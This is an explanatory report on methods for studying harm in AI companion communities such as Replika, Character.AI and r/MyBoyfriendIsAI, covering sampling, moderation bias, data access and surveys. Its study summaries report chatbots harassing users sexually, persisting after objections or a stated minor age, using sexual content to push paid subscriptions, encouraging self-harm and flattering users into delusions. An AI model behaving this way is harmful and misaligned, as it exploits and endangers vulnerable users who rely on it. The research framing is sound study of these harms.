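# How independent researchers can study harm in closed AI companion communities

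## AI companion communities and who controls them

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies sell software for this purpose, such as Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters, and Replika, which supplies a virtual friend or partner. People also use ChatGPT for companionship, though OpenAI sells it as a general assistant. All of these products run on large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to produce likely replies. Companion apps often add a human-like avatar, a personality that the user can adjust and a long memory. *Me, myself and AI* (Muldoon and Mullally, 2025) connects these features with a sense of emotional presence.

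Many users also talk to one another on Reddit, Discord and other sites, where they trade advice, share their chatbot conversations and complain when a company changes its product. Researchers studying whether AI companions hurt people will want to read these discussions, but they often need permission first. A forum is a closed community when its owner or moderators decide who may read, post or do research there. A gatekeeper is the moderator, administrator or organisation whose agreement a researcher needs. Users' conversations with the chatbots are harder to access because they are on the companies' own servers.

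### How many people use AI companions

Any count of AI companion users depends on whether it includes people who use general chatbots, and there are good reasons to include them. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that only 5% of people who turn to AI for emotional support used a chatbot sold for companionship. The report also describes a six-month qualitative study whose participants often began with practical tasks and moved on to more intimate use. Dedicated apps still need separate figures because they may behave worse. In one comparison of replies to adolescents' mental health emergencies, general chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, while companion chatbots did so 22.2% of the time.

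The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults. It found that 49% used chatbots, 10% used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for companionship. JCOTS's figure of 14% for emotional support and companionship combined appears to be the sum of the last two numbers. The true share is probably lower, because respondents could report both uses. Younger people are more likely to use chatbots in these ways. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) has the breakdown for adults, and Silberling's TechCrunch article *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026) covers Pew's separate survey of teenagers.

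*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a much larger figure of 27% of US adults who use the internet. It counts anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Two thirds of this group had used a chatbot to entertain themselves, and 9% had used one for romantic chat. One respondent, asked to describe the relationship, wrote, "I don't have a relationship with AI and I don't want one." The 27% measures how many people have tried something personal or playful with a chatbot, so Pew's narrower questions are the better guide to companionship. Within Elon's group, 83% used ChatGPT and 8% used Character.AI.

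Muldoon and Mullally estimated that dedicated AI companion apps had 68 million monthly and 16 million daily users worldwide in October 2025. They added up traffic figures for 65 Android and 20 Apple apps in the English-language market, so a person who uses two apps counts twice.

Figures for a single company can be just as uncertain. Character.AI's chief executive swore in an October 2026 bankruptcy filing that the app had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of 120 minutes a day on it. A day later, state attorneys general told the same court that it had more than 20 million, as Bot Mutiny reported in *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in October 2025 and later ended it. Rijo (2026) points out in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* that the chief executive did not specify whether his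 averages came from before or after these changes.

### Where users meet and who runs the place

Only a small fraction of these people appear in any forum. Four per cent of US adults is roughly ten million people, but the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, for people with AI partners, had about 28,000 members in October 2025, according to *Many people like Artificial Intelligence, some people love it*, an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Justice. People who join and post differ from those who stay away, so a researcher who treats the first group as representative of both introduces selection bias.

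A company has the most control over communities inside its own app. Character.AI users can publish the characters they create for other people to talk to, as Giella explains in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The company writes the terms and can remove characters or accounts.

The clearest documented case of a company-run forum outside the app is r/CharacterAI, though the company controls it only partly. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’*, a 2026 article about users in revolt over advertisements, usage limits and a new model, describes the subreddit as "partially moderated by the creators of the app". Employees posted a thread there asking for feedback on the model and drew about 1,000 comments, nearly all hostile. One of the forum's top posts at the time was titled "Character ai is dead". Company moderators evidently tolerate a good deal of criticism of the product.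 It is harder to tell whether they tolerate every kind, because Reddit does not show readers whether staff or a volunteer removed a post. Researchers studying self-harm on r/CharacterAI would need to know what the moderators remove before treating the absence of posts about it as a finding.

404 Media also names five subreddits where users look for alternatives or organise against the company: CharacterAIRevolution, CAIRevolution, Characterai_rebellion, characteraiventing and CharacteraiResistance. Judging by their names, the company is unlikely to control them, but who moderates them is undocumented. They also have their own selection bias, because a forum for people who are leaving collects the angriest accounts.

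The moderators of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI appear to control it. The forum calls itself a "restricted community", and its moderators delete posts about whether the chatbots are conscious and ban people for posting them. Members compare partners on ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and other products, so no single company has an obvious reason to run the forum, and there is no record of any company being involved.

Discord servers and private groups are harder to map. A newcomer usually has to join a Discord server before reading it, and a private group may not show up in a search, so nobody can say what share of companion users' conversations takes place there. An "official" server can have volunteer moderators, and an unofficial one can have company staff among its members. Usernames seldom reveal an employer, so researchers can ask the moderators whether they work for the company. They can also save the list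 of moderators on the day of data collection, because it can change overnight.

The hosting platform has authority over all of these people. Reddit, for example, can close a subreddit or replace its moderators, and it sets the terms on which software may collect posts. Even if every moderator of a forum agrees to a study, the researcher may still lack the platform's permission.

### The forum, the logs and the company's records

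An outside researcher might want access to a community's forum, the logs of users' conversations with the chatbot, and the company's internal records of design changes and incidents. Getting into the forum provides only the first. An episode from June 2024 shows how the three would differ in usefulness.

That month people on r/CharacterAI began posting that their characters had become dull. In 404 Media's *‘No Bot is Themselves Anymore’*, one user said that from about June 22 her characters got stuck in loops and lost their distinct personalities. The forum posts are good evidence of what users noticed, when, and how much they minded, but they can't establish whether the characters had changed, because people who noticed nothing had little reason to post.

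Logs from before and after June 22 could settle that. A researcher could measure whether the chatbot's replies became shorter or more repetitive and whether it refused more requests, including for users who never complained. Logs are also the only direct record of who began a sexual exchange, or of what the chatbot replied when a user mentioned suicide. Character.AI stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*.

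Logs would still not show why a change happened. A Character.AI spokesperson told 404 Media that there had been no major changes, then added that the company was "always running tests on feature tweaks" and that some users might have landed in a test version. Finding out which users saw which version, and when, would require the company's internal records. Companies commonly assign users to test versions at random, which makes the test an experiment. If Character.AI did this, it may already have the comparison that an outsider would need to show that a design choice does harm.

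The same store also holds incident records. According to a press release from California's attorney general, summarised by Bot Mutiny in *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the company's data includes risk scores for users it had flagged. Such scores could show how many people the company itself thought were in trouble and, if dated, when it knew. Outsiders cannot reconstruct them from posts or chats. JCOTS counts the lack of incident reporting among the main obstacles to learning about chatbot harms.

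The company that controls a companion community can change. Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. On December 2 it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC the winning bidder for the app, the brand and the AI models, with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). According to The News International's 2026 report on the auction, the deal covers 21 million user accounts. It depends on a court order that would let users' chats move to the buyer without further consent (Rijo, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, 2026).

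*Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that forty-two attorneys general have objected to the Character.AI sale and that the court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data. A hearing on December 7 and 8 will decide whether the sale goes through, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). A buyer could acquire an archive that independent researchers cannot see, and any researcher who had an informal understanding with the old management may have to start over with the new owner.

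### The harms, and four different claims about them

Five kinds of harm come up again and again.

- Emotional dependence: in 2024 a member of r/CharacterAI announced that they were leaving because they had become too "addicted", and the post spread widely after an investor shared a screenshot of it.
- Sexual harassment by the chatbot: MIT researchers who studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI found accounts of chatbots starting sexual dialogue that the user had not prompted, as The Justice relates. (Unprompted is not quite the same as unwanted, and a forum post does not always make clear which it was.)
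- Encouragement of self-harm: JCOTS cites a 2026 study of chat logs from 19 people in which chatbots facilitated or encouraged self-harm in almost 10% of the cases where a user disclosed suicidal thoughts.
- Delusions: a user comes to treat the chatbot's inventions as fact and loses touch with other people's reality. The New York Times documented more than 50 cases of psychological crisis in connection with chatbots within a year, by JCOTS's account, though "crisis" is a wider category than delusion.
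- Grief when a product changes: in 2023 Replika tightened its filters on erotic roleplay, and 404 Media reports that many users went into crisis after what they experienced as rejection by characters they had known for months or years.

These five items are different kinds of evidence. Discussions of AI companions tend to conflate four claims, and it helps to separate them.

Exposure means that a person encountered something that could cause harm. The study of 19 people's logs shows exposure directly because the logs contain the messages, but this does not mean that each message hurt the person who read it.

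Reported harm means that a person describes being worse off and blames the chatbot, or that a relative or clinician does so for them. The Replika users' distress is an example. People who make such reports can be sincere but wrong about the cause.

Prevalence is the share of a defined population that has suffered the harm, so estimating it requires a known population and a representative sample. The "almost 10%" above is a share of disclosures, not of people, and the 19 people were in the study because they had already reported severe psychological harm. It therefore can't be used to estimate how often companion users in general receive such replies.

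*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports an Elon survey of 1,000 respondents from online panels, with a margin of error of 3.68 percentage points. Among companion users, 15% said their chatbot at times made them feel less in touch with reality. Companion users were 27% of adult internet users, which implies that about 4% of adult internet users had this experience. The survey measured a reported feeling, which could be anything from a passing oddness to a psychotic episode, and it may have missed the people who have lost touch with reality most completely.

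Cause is the hardest of the four to establish. To support a claim that a person would have been better off without the chatbot, or with a differently designed one, a researcher needs a comparison. For example, if heavy users of AI companions are lonelier than other people, the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have sought out a chatbot, and a single survey cannot show which. JCOTS finds little population-level evidence so far establishing that particular design features cause emotional harm.

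Experiments can test whether chatbots cause milder harms. In one that JCOTS describes, researchers assigned about 3,000 people to different chatbots. Afterwards, those whose chatbot had affirmed them uncritically found dealing with other people more of an effort. No ethics board would let researchers assign people to a chatbot that encourages suicide, and a study of that size would be too small to measure a rare harm anyway. If a grave harm affects one user in 10,000 each year, about 0.3 cases would be expected in a year-long study of 3,000 people. About 1,200 would be expected among the users of a company with 12 million, and the company would have their logs.

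## Studies of public posts and app reviews

Much of the published research on harm in companion communities uses public text, mostly Reddit posts and app-store reviews. A small team can do this work without the companion company's agreement. Researchers usually download posts, filter out the irrelevant ones, sort the rest into categories (called coding) and check whether two coders working separately choose the same category for each post. A language model now often does the filtering, the coding or both.

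### Filtering

Filtering usually discards nearly all the posts collected. For *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) looked for posts by people describing their own romance with a chatbot. They started with 1,383,641 posts from 60 subreddits and kept 3,383, about one in 400. They kept a post only if a phrase such as "my AI partner" appeared within 80 characters of another sign of a companion relationship, and set aside a further 10,540 posts with weaker signs. This strict filter makes the remaining posts likely to be on topic, but it misses people who write about their companions in other ways. Between 2017 and 2025, discussion in the kept posts shifted from intimacy towards platform rules, technical faults and consequences in the rest of life.

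A loose filter can also mislead, because it lets in irrelevant posts. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) used several language models to code 5,504 posts from eight companion communities. Even though the search terms favoured the language of attachment, only 45% of the posts were about the writer's own relationship with a bot, so researchers cannot assume that every post in such a forum is testimony about one.

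The way researchers select posts can also skew the findings towards harm or benefit. For *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) searched r/Replika for words such as "depressed", "lonely", "suicidal" and "therapist". Negative experiences outnumbered positive ones in the resulting posts, 218 to 144. For *My Boyfriend is AI*, the MIT study of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) took the posts that members had ranked highest. Of these, 25.4% described a clear net benefit and 3.0% a net harm. The products and years also differ, but much of the gap must come from one team searching for distress and the other selecting for popularity. Neither ratio measures how companions affect their users in general.

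### Coding and agreement

Two coders will agree on many posts by luck, especially when harm is rare. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of posts on which the coders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each coder marks 10% of posts as harmful at random, they will agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 94%, kappa is 0.12 / 0.18, or about 0.67, which researchers commonly treat as acceptable.

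In *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues analysed 111 r/replika posts and their comments. They reported a kappa of 0.805 but calculated it from only two posts, so it adds little to their findings. Their account of users who felt betrayed after software updates is still worth reading.

In the largest of these studies, *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), human annotators checked a language model's work by reading a passage with the model's answer and judging whether the answer fitted. This method catches wrong answers better than omissions, and annotators may accept a plausible label that they would not have chosen themselves. When the MIT team ran the same coding task through two models, agreement was only moderate, with an average correlation of 0.516 where a post could have one label and an average overlap of 0.506 where it could have several.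 Small percentages from that study, such as the 1.7% of posts that mentioned suicidal thoughts (about 26 posts), could change considerably if another model did the coding.

### Replika, 2017 to 2023

Laestadius and colleagues searched for posts in April 2021 and found 742. After removing duplicates, empty posts and posts unrelated to mental health, they coded the remaining 582, from 500 usernames, by hand. The coders also installed Replika to learn how it worked. The software has changed several times since, so the findings apply to an earlier version, but the pattern the researchers described still holds.

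Researchers studying Replika described what they called emotional dependence, in which a person stays attached to the chatbot and wants to keep using it even when it makes them unhappy. It began when someone who needed support got at least some from Replika. Because Replika also seemed to have feelings, users came to believe that it needed them and tried to look after it. The researchers thought this set emotional dependence apart from ordinary overuse of technology. Dependent users suffered when Replika responded badly to something they had confided, when it made demands on them, and when the company changed its features.

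Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, used screenshots of users' own chats posted to r/replika between March 2017 and March 2023. Software extracted the text from the images and identified the speaker by which side of the screen each message was on. This produced 35,390 excerpts and accompanying posts from 10,149 users. Two researchers coded a random 2,000 by hand, building a list of 13 harmful behaviours as they went, and GPT-4o coded the rest. GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders, measured by kappa, was 0.66.

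They sorted the harmful cases into six groups:

| Group | Share of harmful cases |
|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% |
| Breaches of the relationship, such as manipulation or "infidelity" | 25.9% |
| False information | 18.7% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% |

Zhang and colleagues also classified each case by who started the harmful exchange and how directly the chatbot took part. That distinction matters for a company's responsibility because a chatbot that proposes self-harm fails differently from one that goes along with a user who has raised it.

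The overall rate of harmful behaviour, 29.3% of excerpts, is less reliable than the categories. The human coders found harm in 454 of their 2,000 excerpts, or 22.7%. Chance would very rarely produce a gap of more than six points with a random sample of that size, so GPT-4o probably labelled some excerpts harmful that the humans would not have. (The humans may have missed some cases early on, while their list was still changing.) The definition of harm is also broad. It includes potential harm that no user complained of, and one example of false information is Replika saying that the French Open is a golf tournament. Some members also staged scenes, handing the chatbot a virtual gun to see what it would do and posting the result.

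The screenshots still show what the chatbot wrote, which a complaint does not. In one, a user replies "die" to a question about how to treat themselves the next day, and Replika tells them to enjoy the moment. In the previous section's terms, this is evidence of exposure, while most posts are evidence of reported harm. But the users chose which exchanges to capture and where to crop them, so a reader can't see what came before.

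App store reviews come from a different population. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 English reviews of Replika from the US Google Play Store, dated September 2017 to October 2023. They dropped 51,730 for being very short or fairly long, then used software to keep only those with a negative tone, which left 35,105. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. Two people read all 1,040 and rejected 240, leaving 800.

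Of the 800 reviews, 22.1% described a chatbot that persisted after the user objected, and 13.2% described an unwanted exchange of photos. In 11.6%, the chatbot started something sexual and then asked for money to continue, often by sending a blurred picture that only subscribers could open. Safety features failed in 10.6%: users told the chatbot to stop, downvoted its messages or set the relationship to "brother", but it carried on. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors. Many reviews were too brief to be much use, and the researchers could not tell what had happened in 39.6% of the 800.

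The dataset probably contains more than the 800 complaints found. People checked every review that the model flagged, but apart from a test set of 500, they did not check the ones it did not flag. Removing longer reviews, which saved money on the model, may also have removed some of the most detailed accounts.

### ChatGPT partners, Character.AI and teenagers

The newer studies cover more products and use language models for nearly all the coding. In the MIT study, researchers collected 1,506 posts written on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI between December 2024 and August 2025 and had Claude Sonnet 4 classify them on 19 dimensions. Relationships with ChatGPT or another OpenAI system were mentioned in 36.7% of posts, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. People more often described falling into the relationship while using the chatbot for something else (10.2%) than seeking one out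 (6.5%).

Members acknowledged emotional dependence in 9.5% of posts, some loss of touch with reality in 4.6%, and avoidance of relationships with people in 4.3%. The most common kind of distress followed changes to the model. Coping with updates and loss was one of the six main themes, with 16.73% of posts, and members described the move from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in 2025 as a bereavement.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues counted posts, although they describe the result as the share of "users" who benefited. These were the posts the community liked best, in a forum that people join because they value these relationships. Members whose relationships had gone badly had less reason to post there and less chance of being voted up. The researchers acknowledge selection bias beside the headline result. It affects the 3.0% much more than the account of grief after an update, which is informative even if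 only a few people posted honestly.

Agarwal and colleagues analysed 248,830 posts from seven subreddits, up to October 2025. Most came from r/replika (155,025) and r/CharacterAI (70,445). From r/CharacterAI they took only posts with over 25 more upvotes than downvotes, so complaints that other members ignored or disliked are missing. They then used a language model to find passages in which a person expressed a need and the chatbot responded. The results are based only on the 8,207 passages it found, which came from at most one in 30 posts.

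The model labeled the chatbot's role in each passage, then listed harms and signs of addiction. The roles of romantic partner and "soulmate" were associated with signs that the chatbot had come to dominate someone's thinking. Disruption to daily life was most common when the chatbot acted as a coach (25% of those passages, compared with 17% for friends).

The model's categories of harm and addiction are very broad, which affects how far its results can be trusted. The researchers give the example of a person who sent a companion a photograph of a burrito and was left "blushing and squirming and completely distracted at work". The model recorded the distraction as a harm and also found two signs of addiction. A friend reading the same message would probably see someone enjoying a flirtation. This isn't a malfunction, since human annotators accepted 93% of the model's statements of harm and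 80% of its addiction labels on small samples. The researchers say that the categories are not diagnoses.

Teenagers are a harder group to find, because Reddit does not publish users' ages. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) began with 895,600 posts from 260 subreddits. It scored posts by keyword, with extra points when attachment appeared alongside distress, and kept 9,884. GPT-4o-mini then labelled the posts likely to come from someone aged 13 to 17, using stated ages and clues such as mentions of exams or parents. In a test on 1,000 posts, 95.4% of its teenage labels were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the teenagers' posts.

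The model next copied out passages, and a program discarded any that did not match the original post word for word, which is a good safeguard against invented quotations. This left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts, which the researchers grouped using clustering software and their own reading.

The accounts include a user who felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, much as Laestadius and colleagues had described in Replika users years before. Another user had a panic attack when the site was down. In another account, a chatbot continued a sexual scene after the user said they were underage. The theme of 801 posts was sexual or gendered behaviour that went against the user's wishes or reinforced stereotypes. The posts were chosen for signs of trouble and nobody verified the posters' ages, so this count can't be used to estimate what share of teenagers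 have had such experiences.

### What posts can establish

These studies are best at showing what kinds of harm occur. Unwanted sexual behaviour appears in screenshots on r/replika, in reviews on Google Play and in posts about several products that appear to come from teenagers. Different people control these places, and their users have different reasons for writing, so it is unlikely that they all invented the same complaint. Posts are also good for studying how a harm develops, such as the order in which users feel comfort, attachment, guilt and distress, and they can help researchers decide what to ask about in a survey.

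These studies don't establish how common harm is, because nobody knows how well the people who post represent all users. Establishing cause is nearly as difficult. The best attempt among them is a timeline in the app-store paper. Harassment complaints rose as a share of reviews around September 2022, when Replika's avatars became able to send selfies, and peaked at 2.97% that December, when Replika extended erotic selfies to male avatars. (The paper's text once dates the peak to December 2023, but its data end in October 2023 and its timeline points to 2022.) Complaints fell sharply after Italy's data protection authority acted against the app and the company restricted sexual features.

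This is decent evidence that the company's design decisions changed what the chatbot did to people. It's weaker than an experiment because press coverage in early 2023 may have changed who wrote reviews, and there was no comparison group whose app stayed the same. It also doesn't show whether the people who complained were worse off a month later.

### A worked example of moderation bias

Suppose users write 1,000 posts in a company-run forum, and 100 of them describe harm. The moderators remove 60% of the harm posts, perhaps under a rule against "negativity", and 10% of the others for ordinary reasons such as spam. That leaves 40 harm posts and 810 others, so a researcher who arrives later finds that 4.7% of the posts describe harm, when the original share was 10%.

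The researcher could not detect this problem from the 850 remaining posts, even if two coders agreed on every one. A larger sample would only make the wrong estimate more precise. If the researcher knew the removal rates, 60% for harm posts and 10% for the others, they could divide each count by the share of posts that remained. Dividing 40 by 0.4 recovers the original 100 harm posts, and dividing 810 by 0.9 recovers the other 900.

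Public posts understate harm even more when harmed users are more likely to leave. In a hypothetical case, 20,000 people have tried the app and it has harmed 2,000 of them, again 10%. Half of the harmed users and a fifth of the others have quit both the app and the forum, leaving 1,000 harmed users among the remaining 15,400. If everyone still there is equally likely to post, about 65 of every 1,000 posts will describe harm, and after the same moderation the visible share is 3.0%.

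Some people also stay but never post. If shame makes the remaining harmed users post half as often as others, the visible share drops to 1.5%. If anger makes them post five times as often, it rises to about 13%, which is above the true figure despite moderation.

| Who writes the posts | Harm posts per 1,000 written | Share a researcher sees |
|---|---|---|
| All users, equally often | 100 | 4.7% |
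| Only those who have not quit | 65 | 3.0% |
| The same, with harmed users posting half as often | 34 | 1.5% |
| The same, with harmed users posting five times as often | 258 | 13% |

The true share of harmed users is 10% in every row. All these rates are invented, and real ones could be milder or worse. Moderation that targets harm posts always lowers the visible share. Silence among harmed users also lowers it, but anger raises it, so a researcher can't treat the published figure as a minimum.

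### Reddit's and Discord's rules

Until 2023 Reddit was unusually open to researchers. Laestadius and colleagues, and later Zhang and colleagues, used Pushshift, an outside archive that held nearly every public post. In June 2023 Reddit tightened access to its API, the interface through which software requests posts. Henriksen and colleagues, who collected 1,993 posts from r/replika in May 2024, report that the new policies largely reserved bulk extraction for moderators and similar roles. Pataranutaporn and colleagues had only top-ranked posts because they faced the same kind of limit.

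Reddit still permits some academic work. Its 2024 Public Content Policy directed academics to a programme called Reddit for Researchers, and in late 2025 the company began requiring new API users to get approval before collecting data. Its developer rules require anyone holding Reddit data to erase posts that users have deleted, even from anonymised copies. These terms change often, so a study should record the version in force on the day of collection.

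Several recent teams have gone around the API. Agarwal and colleagues, Chang and colleagues, and the authors of the teenage study all used Arctic Shift, another outside archive. It gives them full histories instead of a thousand or so posts, but Reddit does not run it, and Pushshift's fate shows how quickly such a source can close. (Whether researchers may use public posts without their authors' consent is a separate question.)

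Discord is more restrictive. Its terms forbid scraping without written permission, and it bans people from automating ordinary user accounts. Researchers can collect messages with a bot, but someone with authority over the server has to add it, even if anyone may join the server. All the studies in this section used Reddit or Google Play, so they miss whatever companion users say on Discord.

### Detecting removals

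The most direct way to test whether moderators remove harm posts more often than other posts is to take repeated snapshots. A researcher could collect new posts every hour, for example, and check each one again after a day, a week and a month. Reddit usually marks posts removed by moderators differently from posts deleted by the user, so the researcher can count them separately. Someone who doesn't know which posts survived then codes every captured post for harm, and the researcher compares the removal rates for harm posts and other posts. A few dozen harm posts would be enough to show the worked example's gap of 60% against 10% clearly, while a gap of 15% against 10% would take several hundred.

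The deletion rule complicates this method, which depends on keeping text that has since disappeared. One solution is to code posts soon after capture, erase the text of any that their authors delete, and keep only the tallies. Snapshots also miss posts that an automatic filter blocks before anyone sees them.

An outside archive can do part of the same job if it captured posts before moderators got to them. To check that Arctic Shift was complete, Agarwal and colleagues compared it with 1,000 recent posts from each forum, fetched through Reddit's own API, and found complete overlap. The archive seems to have been complete, but the result doesn't show that moderators removed nothing, since a post that was removed before either source captured it would be absent from both. The teenage study dropped posts with deleted or removed text, as most studies do. Counting these posts by forum and month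 before dropping them would take little work and show where moderation was heaviest.

Where no snapshots exist, researchers can compare a forum with those that split from it. If r/CharacterAI has almost no posts about self-harm in a given month and the breakaway forums have many, the difference may be due to moderation, or to angrier or more badly hurt people having moved. Comparing posts on a topic that moderators have no reason to suppress, such as an outage, helps to tell these apart. If users of both forums discuss the outage equally often but only those on the breakaway forums discuss self-harm, a general difference in how much people complain is less likely to be the reason.

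App reviews are a useful third source because the companion company does not moderate Google Play, though it can report reviews to Google. The Replika complaints of late 2022 would make a good test. Zhang and colleagues' data run to March 2023, so a researcher could check whether complaints on r/replika rose and fell in the same months. If reviews surged but forum complaints did not, the researcher would have reason to ask the forum's moderators what they had removed.

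None of these methods recovers posts that people decided not to write. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI bans discussion of chatbot consciousness, so someone who has come to believe that their partner is a trapped, living mind would break the rules by saying so, and regular members know it. The MIT study classed 4.6% of posts from this forum as showing a loss of touch with reality, but the forum's rules prohibit the clearest signs of it.

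## Surveys and interviews with users recruited elsewhere

Some people never post about their AI companion, and others leave the forum before a researcher arrives. To reach them, researchers use off-platform recruitment, which means finding participants through channels the companion company does not control, each with its own selection bias. They can ask participants about things that posts rarely mention, such as when they started using the chatbot, how many hours they spend with it and why they stopped.

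| Route | Whom researchers tend to reach | Whom they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Probability survey | A cross-section of adults, including people who quit | Users of small apps, people too ill to answer |
| Paid online panel | Hundreds of users of one app, all used to surveys | People who have no time for surveys or leave the panel |
| Support or recovery group | People who blame a chatbot and want help | People who still trust the chatbot or recovered alone |
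| Clinicians | People ill enough to be in treatment | Patients whose clinician never asked about chatbots |
| Families and lawyers | People who have died or cannot speak for themselves | People whose relatives know nothing, cases too weak for court |
| Press coverage | Dramatic cases, which a reporter may have checked | People with milder troubles or a wish for privacy |
| Public call | People with strong feelings and an hour to spare | Anyone who does not recognise themselves in the wording |

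### Random samples

A probability survey draws people at random from a known population, such as all US adults. Of the routes in the table, only this one can give a rate of harm among users in general, but it is hard to do when users are rare. If 1% of adults use an app, a researcher who wants 400 users has to screen about 40,000 people. Pew's survey of 5,119 adults would contain about 51 users.

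A survey might reasonably aim for 400 users. If 5% of them report some harm, that is 20 people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 7%. Twenty people are too few to compare versions of the app. If a harm affects one user in 1,000, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of the 400 has experienced it.

Screening mistakes can put many non-users in the sample. Suppose 400 of the 40,000 people screened use the app, and 1% of the other 39,600 tick its name by accident or because they hope for a paid follow-up. That adds 396 false users, so about half of the "users" would never have opened the app. Adding an invented app to the list helps, because anyone who claims to use it is probably ticking carelessly.

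A survey can avoid the problem of rarity by asking a broader question, but its results then depend more on the wording. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study of 19 people's logs, lists several national surveys of US teenagers. One found that 13% used generative AI for emotional support, and another that 52% regularly used AI for companionship. In a third, 42% said that they or someone they knew had had an AI companion in the past year. That figure is not the share of teenagers who had one, because a whole class may know the same user.

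Few research teams can afford to screen 40,000 people to find users of one app. Most recruit from groups that someone else has already assembled, such as a panel or a support group.

### Paid panels and company lists

Prolific is a company that pays people to take part in studies. Its members fill in profiles, so researchers can invite only those who say they use a particular app. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, used it to find 1,182 adult users of Character.AI in the United States and paid each $4 for a ten-minute survey. Participants had to have used the app for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. Those conditions exclude people who tried the app once, but also anyone who deleted it after a bad first week.

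Surveys of volunteers may also miss the heaviest users. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* describes an MIT Media Lab survey of 404 regular companion users. Only 15% logged on every day, and more than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour. Character.AI's chief executive swore that its users averaged 120 minutes a day. Differences between the products and errors in self-reported use could explain some of the gap, but heavy users may also be less likely to fill in a questionnaire.

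A list of users from the company itself looks like a better source than a panel, and the best-known survey of Replika users relied on one. For *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for over a month. In late 2021 they emailed people chosen at random "from a list of app users" and gave each participant a $20 gift card for a survey of 40 to 60 minutes. Ninety per cent of the students were lonely by a standard scale, and thirty wrote, unprompted, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

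According to 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?*, a Reddit user had posted an invitation to the study that came from Replika. The company was therefore a gatekeeper, so this was not off-platform recruitment. Replika later promoted the result on Reddit, and its founder discussed it on podcasts.

The 30 accounts deserve to be taken seriously, and a researcher who asked only about harm would have missed them. But they do not show that Replika lowers the risk of suicide. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows what these students would have done without it. People who quit in the first month because of a chatbot were not eligible. A survey can also record suicides that people say they avoided, but anyone who died could not answer, so the absence of deaths from the results is uninformative.

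Very few participants complained. Two mentioned discomfort with Replika's sexual conversations, and one felt dependent on it. But the researchers had not set out to count harms, and the students answered before harassment complaints surged in late 2022 and before users grieved over the 2023 filters. Maples and colleagues warn of selection bias and call for further study before anyone draws conclusions about the app's benefits.

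### Support and recovery groups

People who think a chatbot harmed them have begun to organise. Etienne Brisson, a young entrepreneur in Quebec, founded the Human Line Project in March 2025, while his uncle was in a psychiatric hospital and still talking to an AI companion he believed could love. The project runs a Discord server and four video meetings a week for people coming out of delusions and for their relatives. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports that the organisers now vet newcomers because defenders of AI trolled early meetings. This makes the group a closed community too, though no AI company controls it.

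Researchers at Stanford used a group of this kind to find people who said they had been through what the press calls delusional spirals, in which a long exchange with a chatbot draws someone into false beliefs. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine such people for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*. According to the team's conference poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), all nine came from one online community and each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Interviews began in November 2025, and by April 2026 the team had fifteen participants.

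The nine participants often began with a practical task and drifted into emotional support, role-play or intense collaboration on a theory or technical project. The chatbot praised their work until some of them treated it as an "intellectual authority". Several came to believe it was alive, and some formed romantic attachments they had not been looking for. Some acted on their beliefs by contacting outsiders or pursuing patents, and participants described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships. Interviews are a good way to learn about this sequence because the interviewer can ask what happened next, whereas a forum post usually covers only what its author wanted to tell.

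All nine had concluded that something had gone wrong. People who still believe their chatbot is conscious would not describe themselves as having had a delusional spiral, so recruiting this way misses people who are in the middle of one. Members of a support group also hear one another's stories every week and may come to tell their own in the group's terms.

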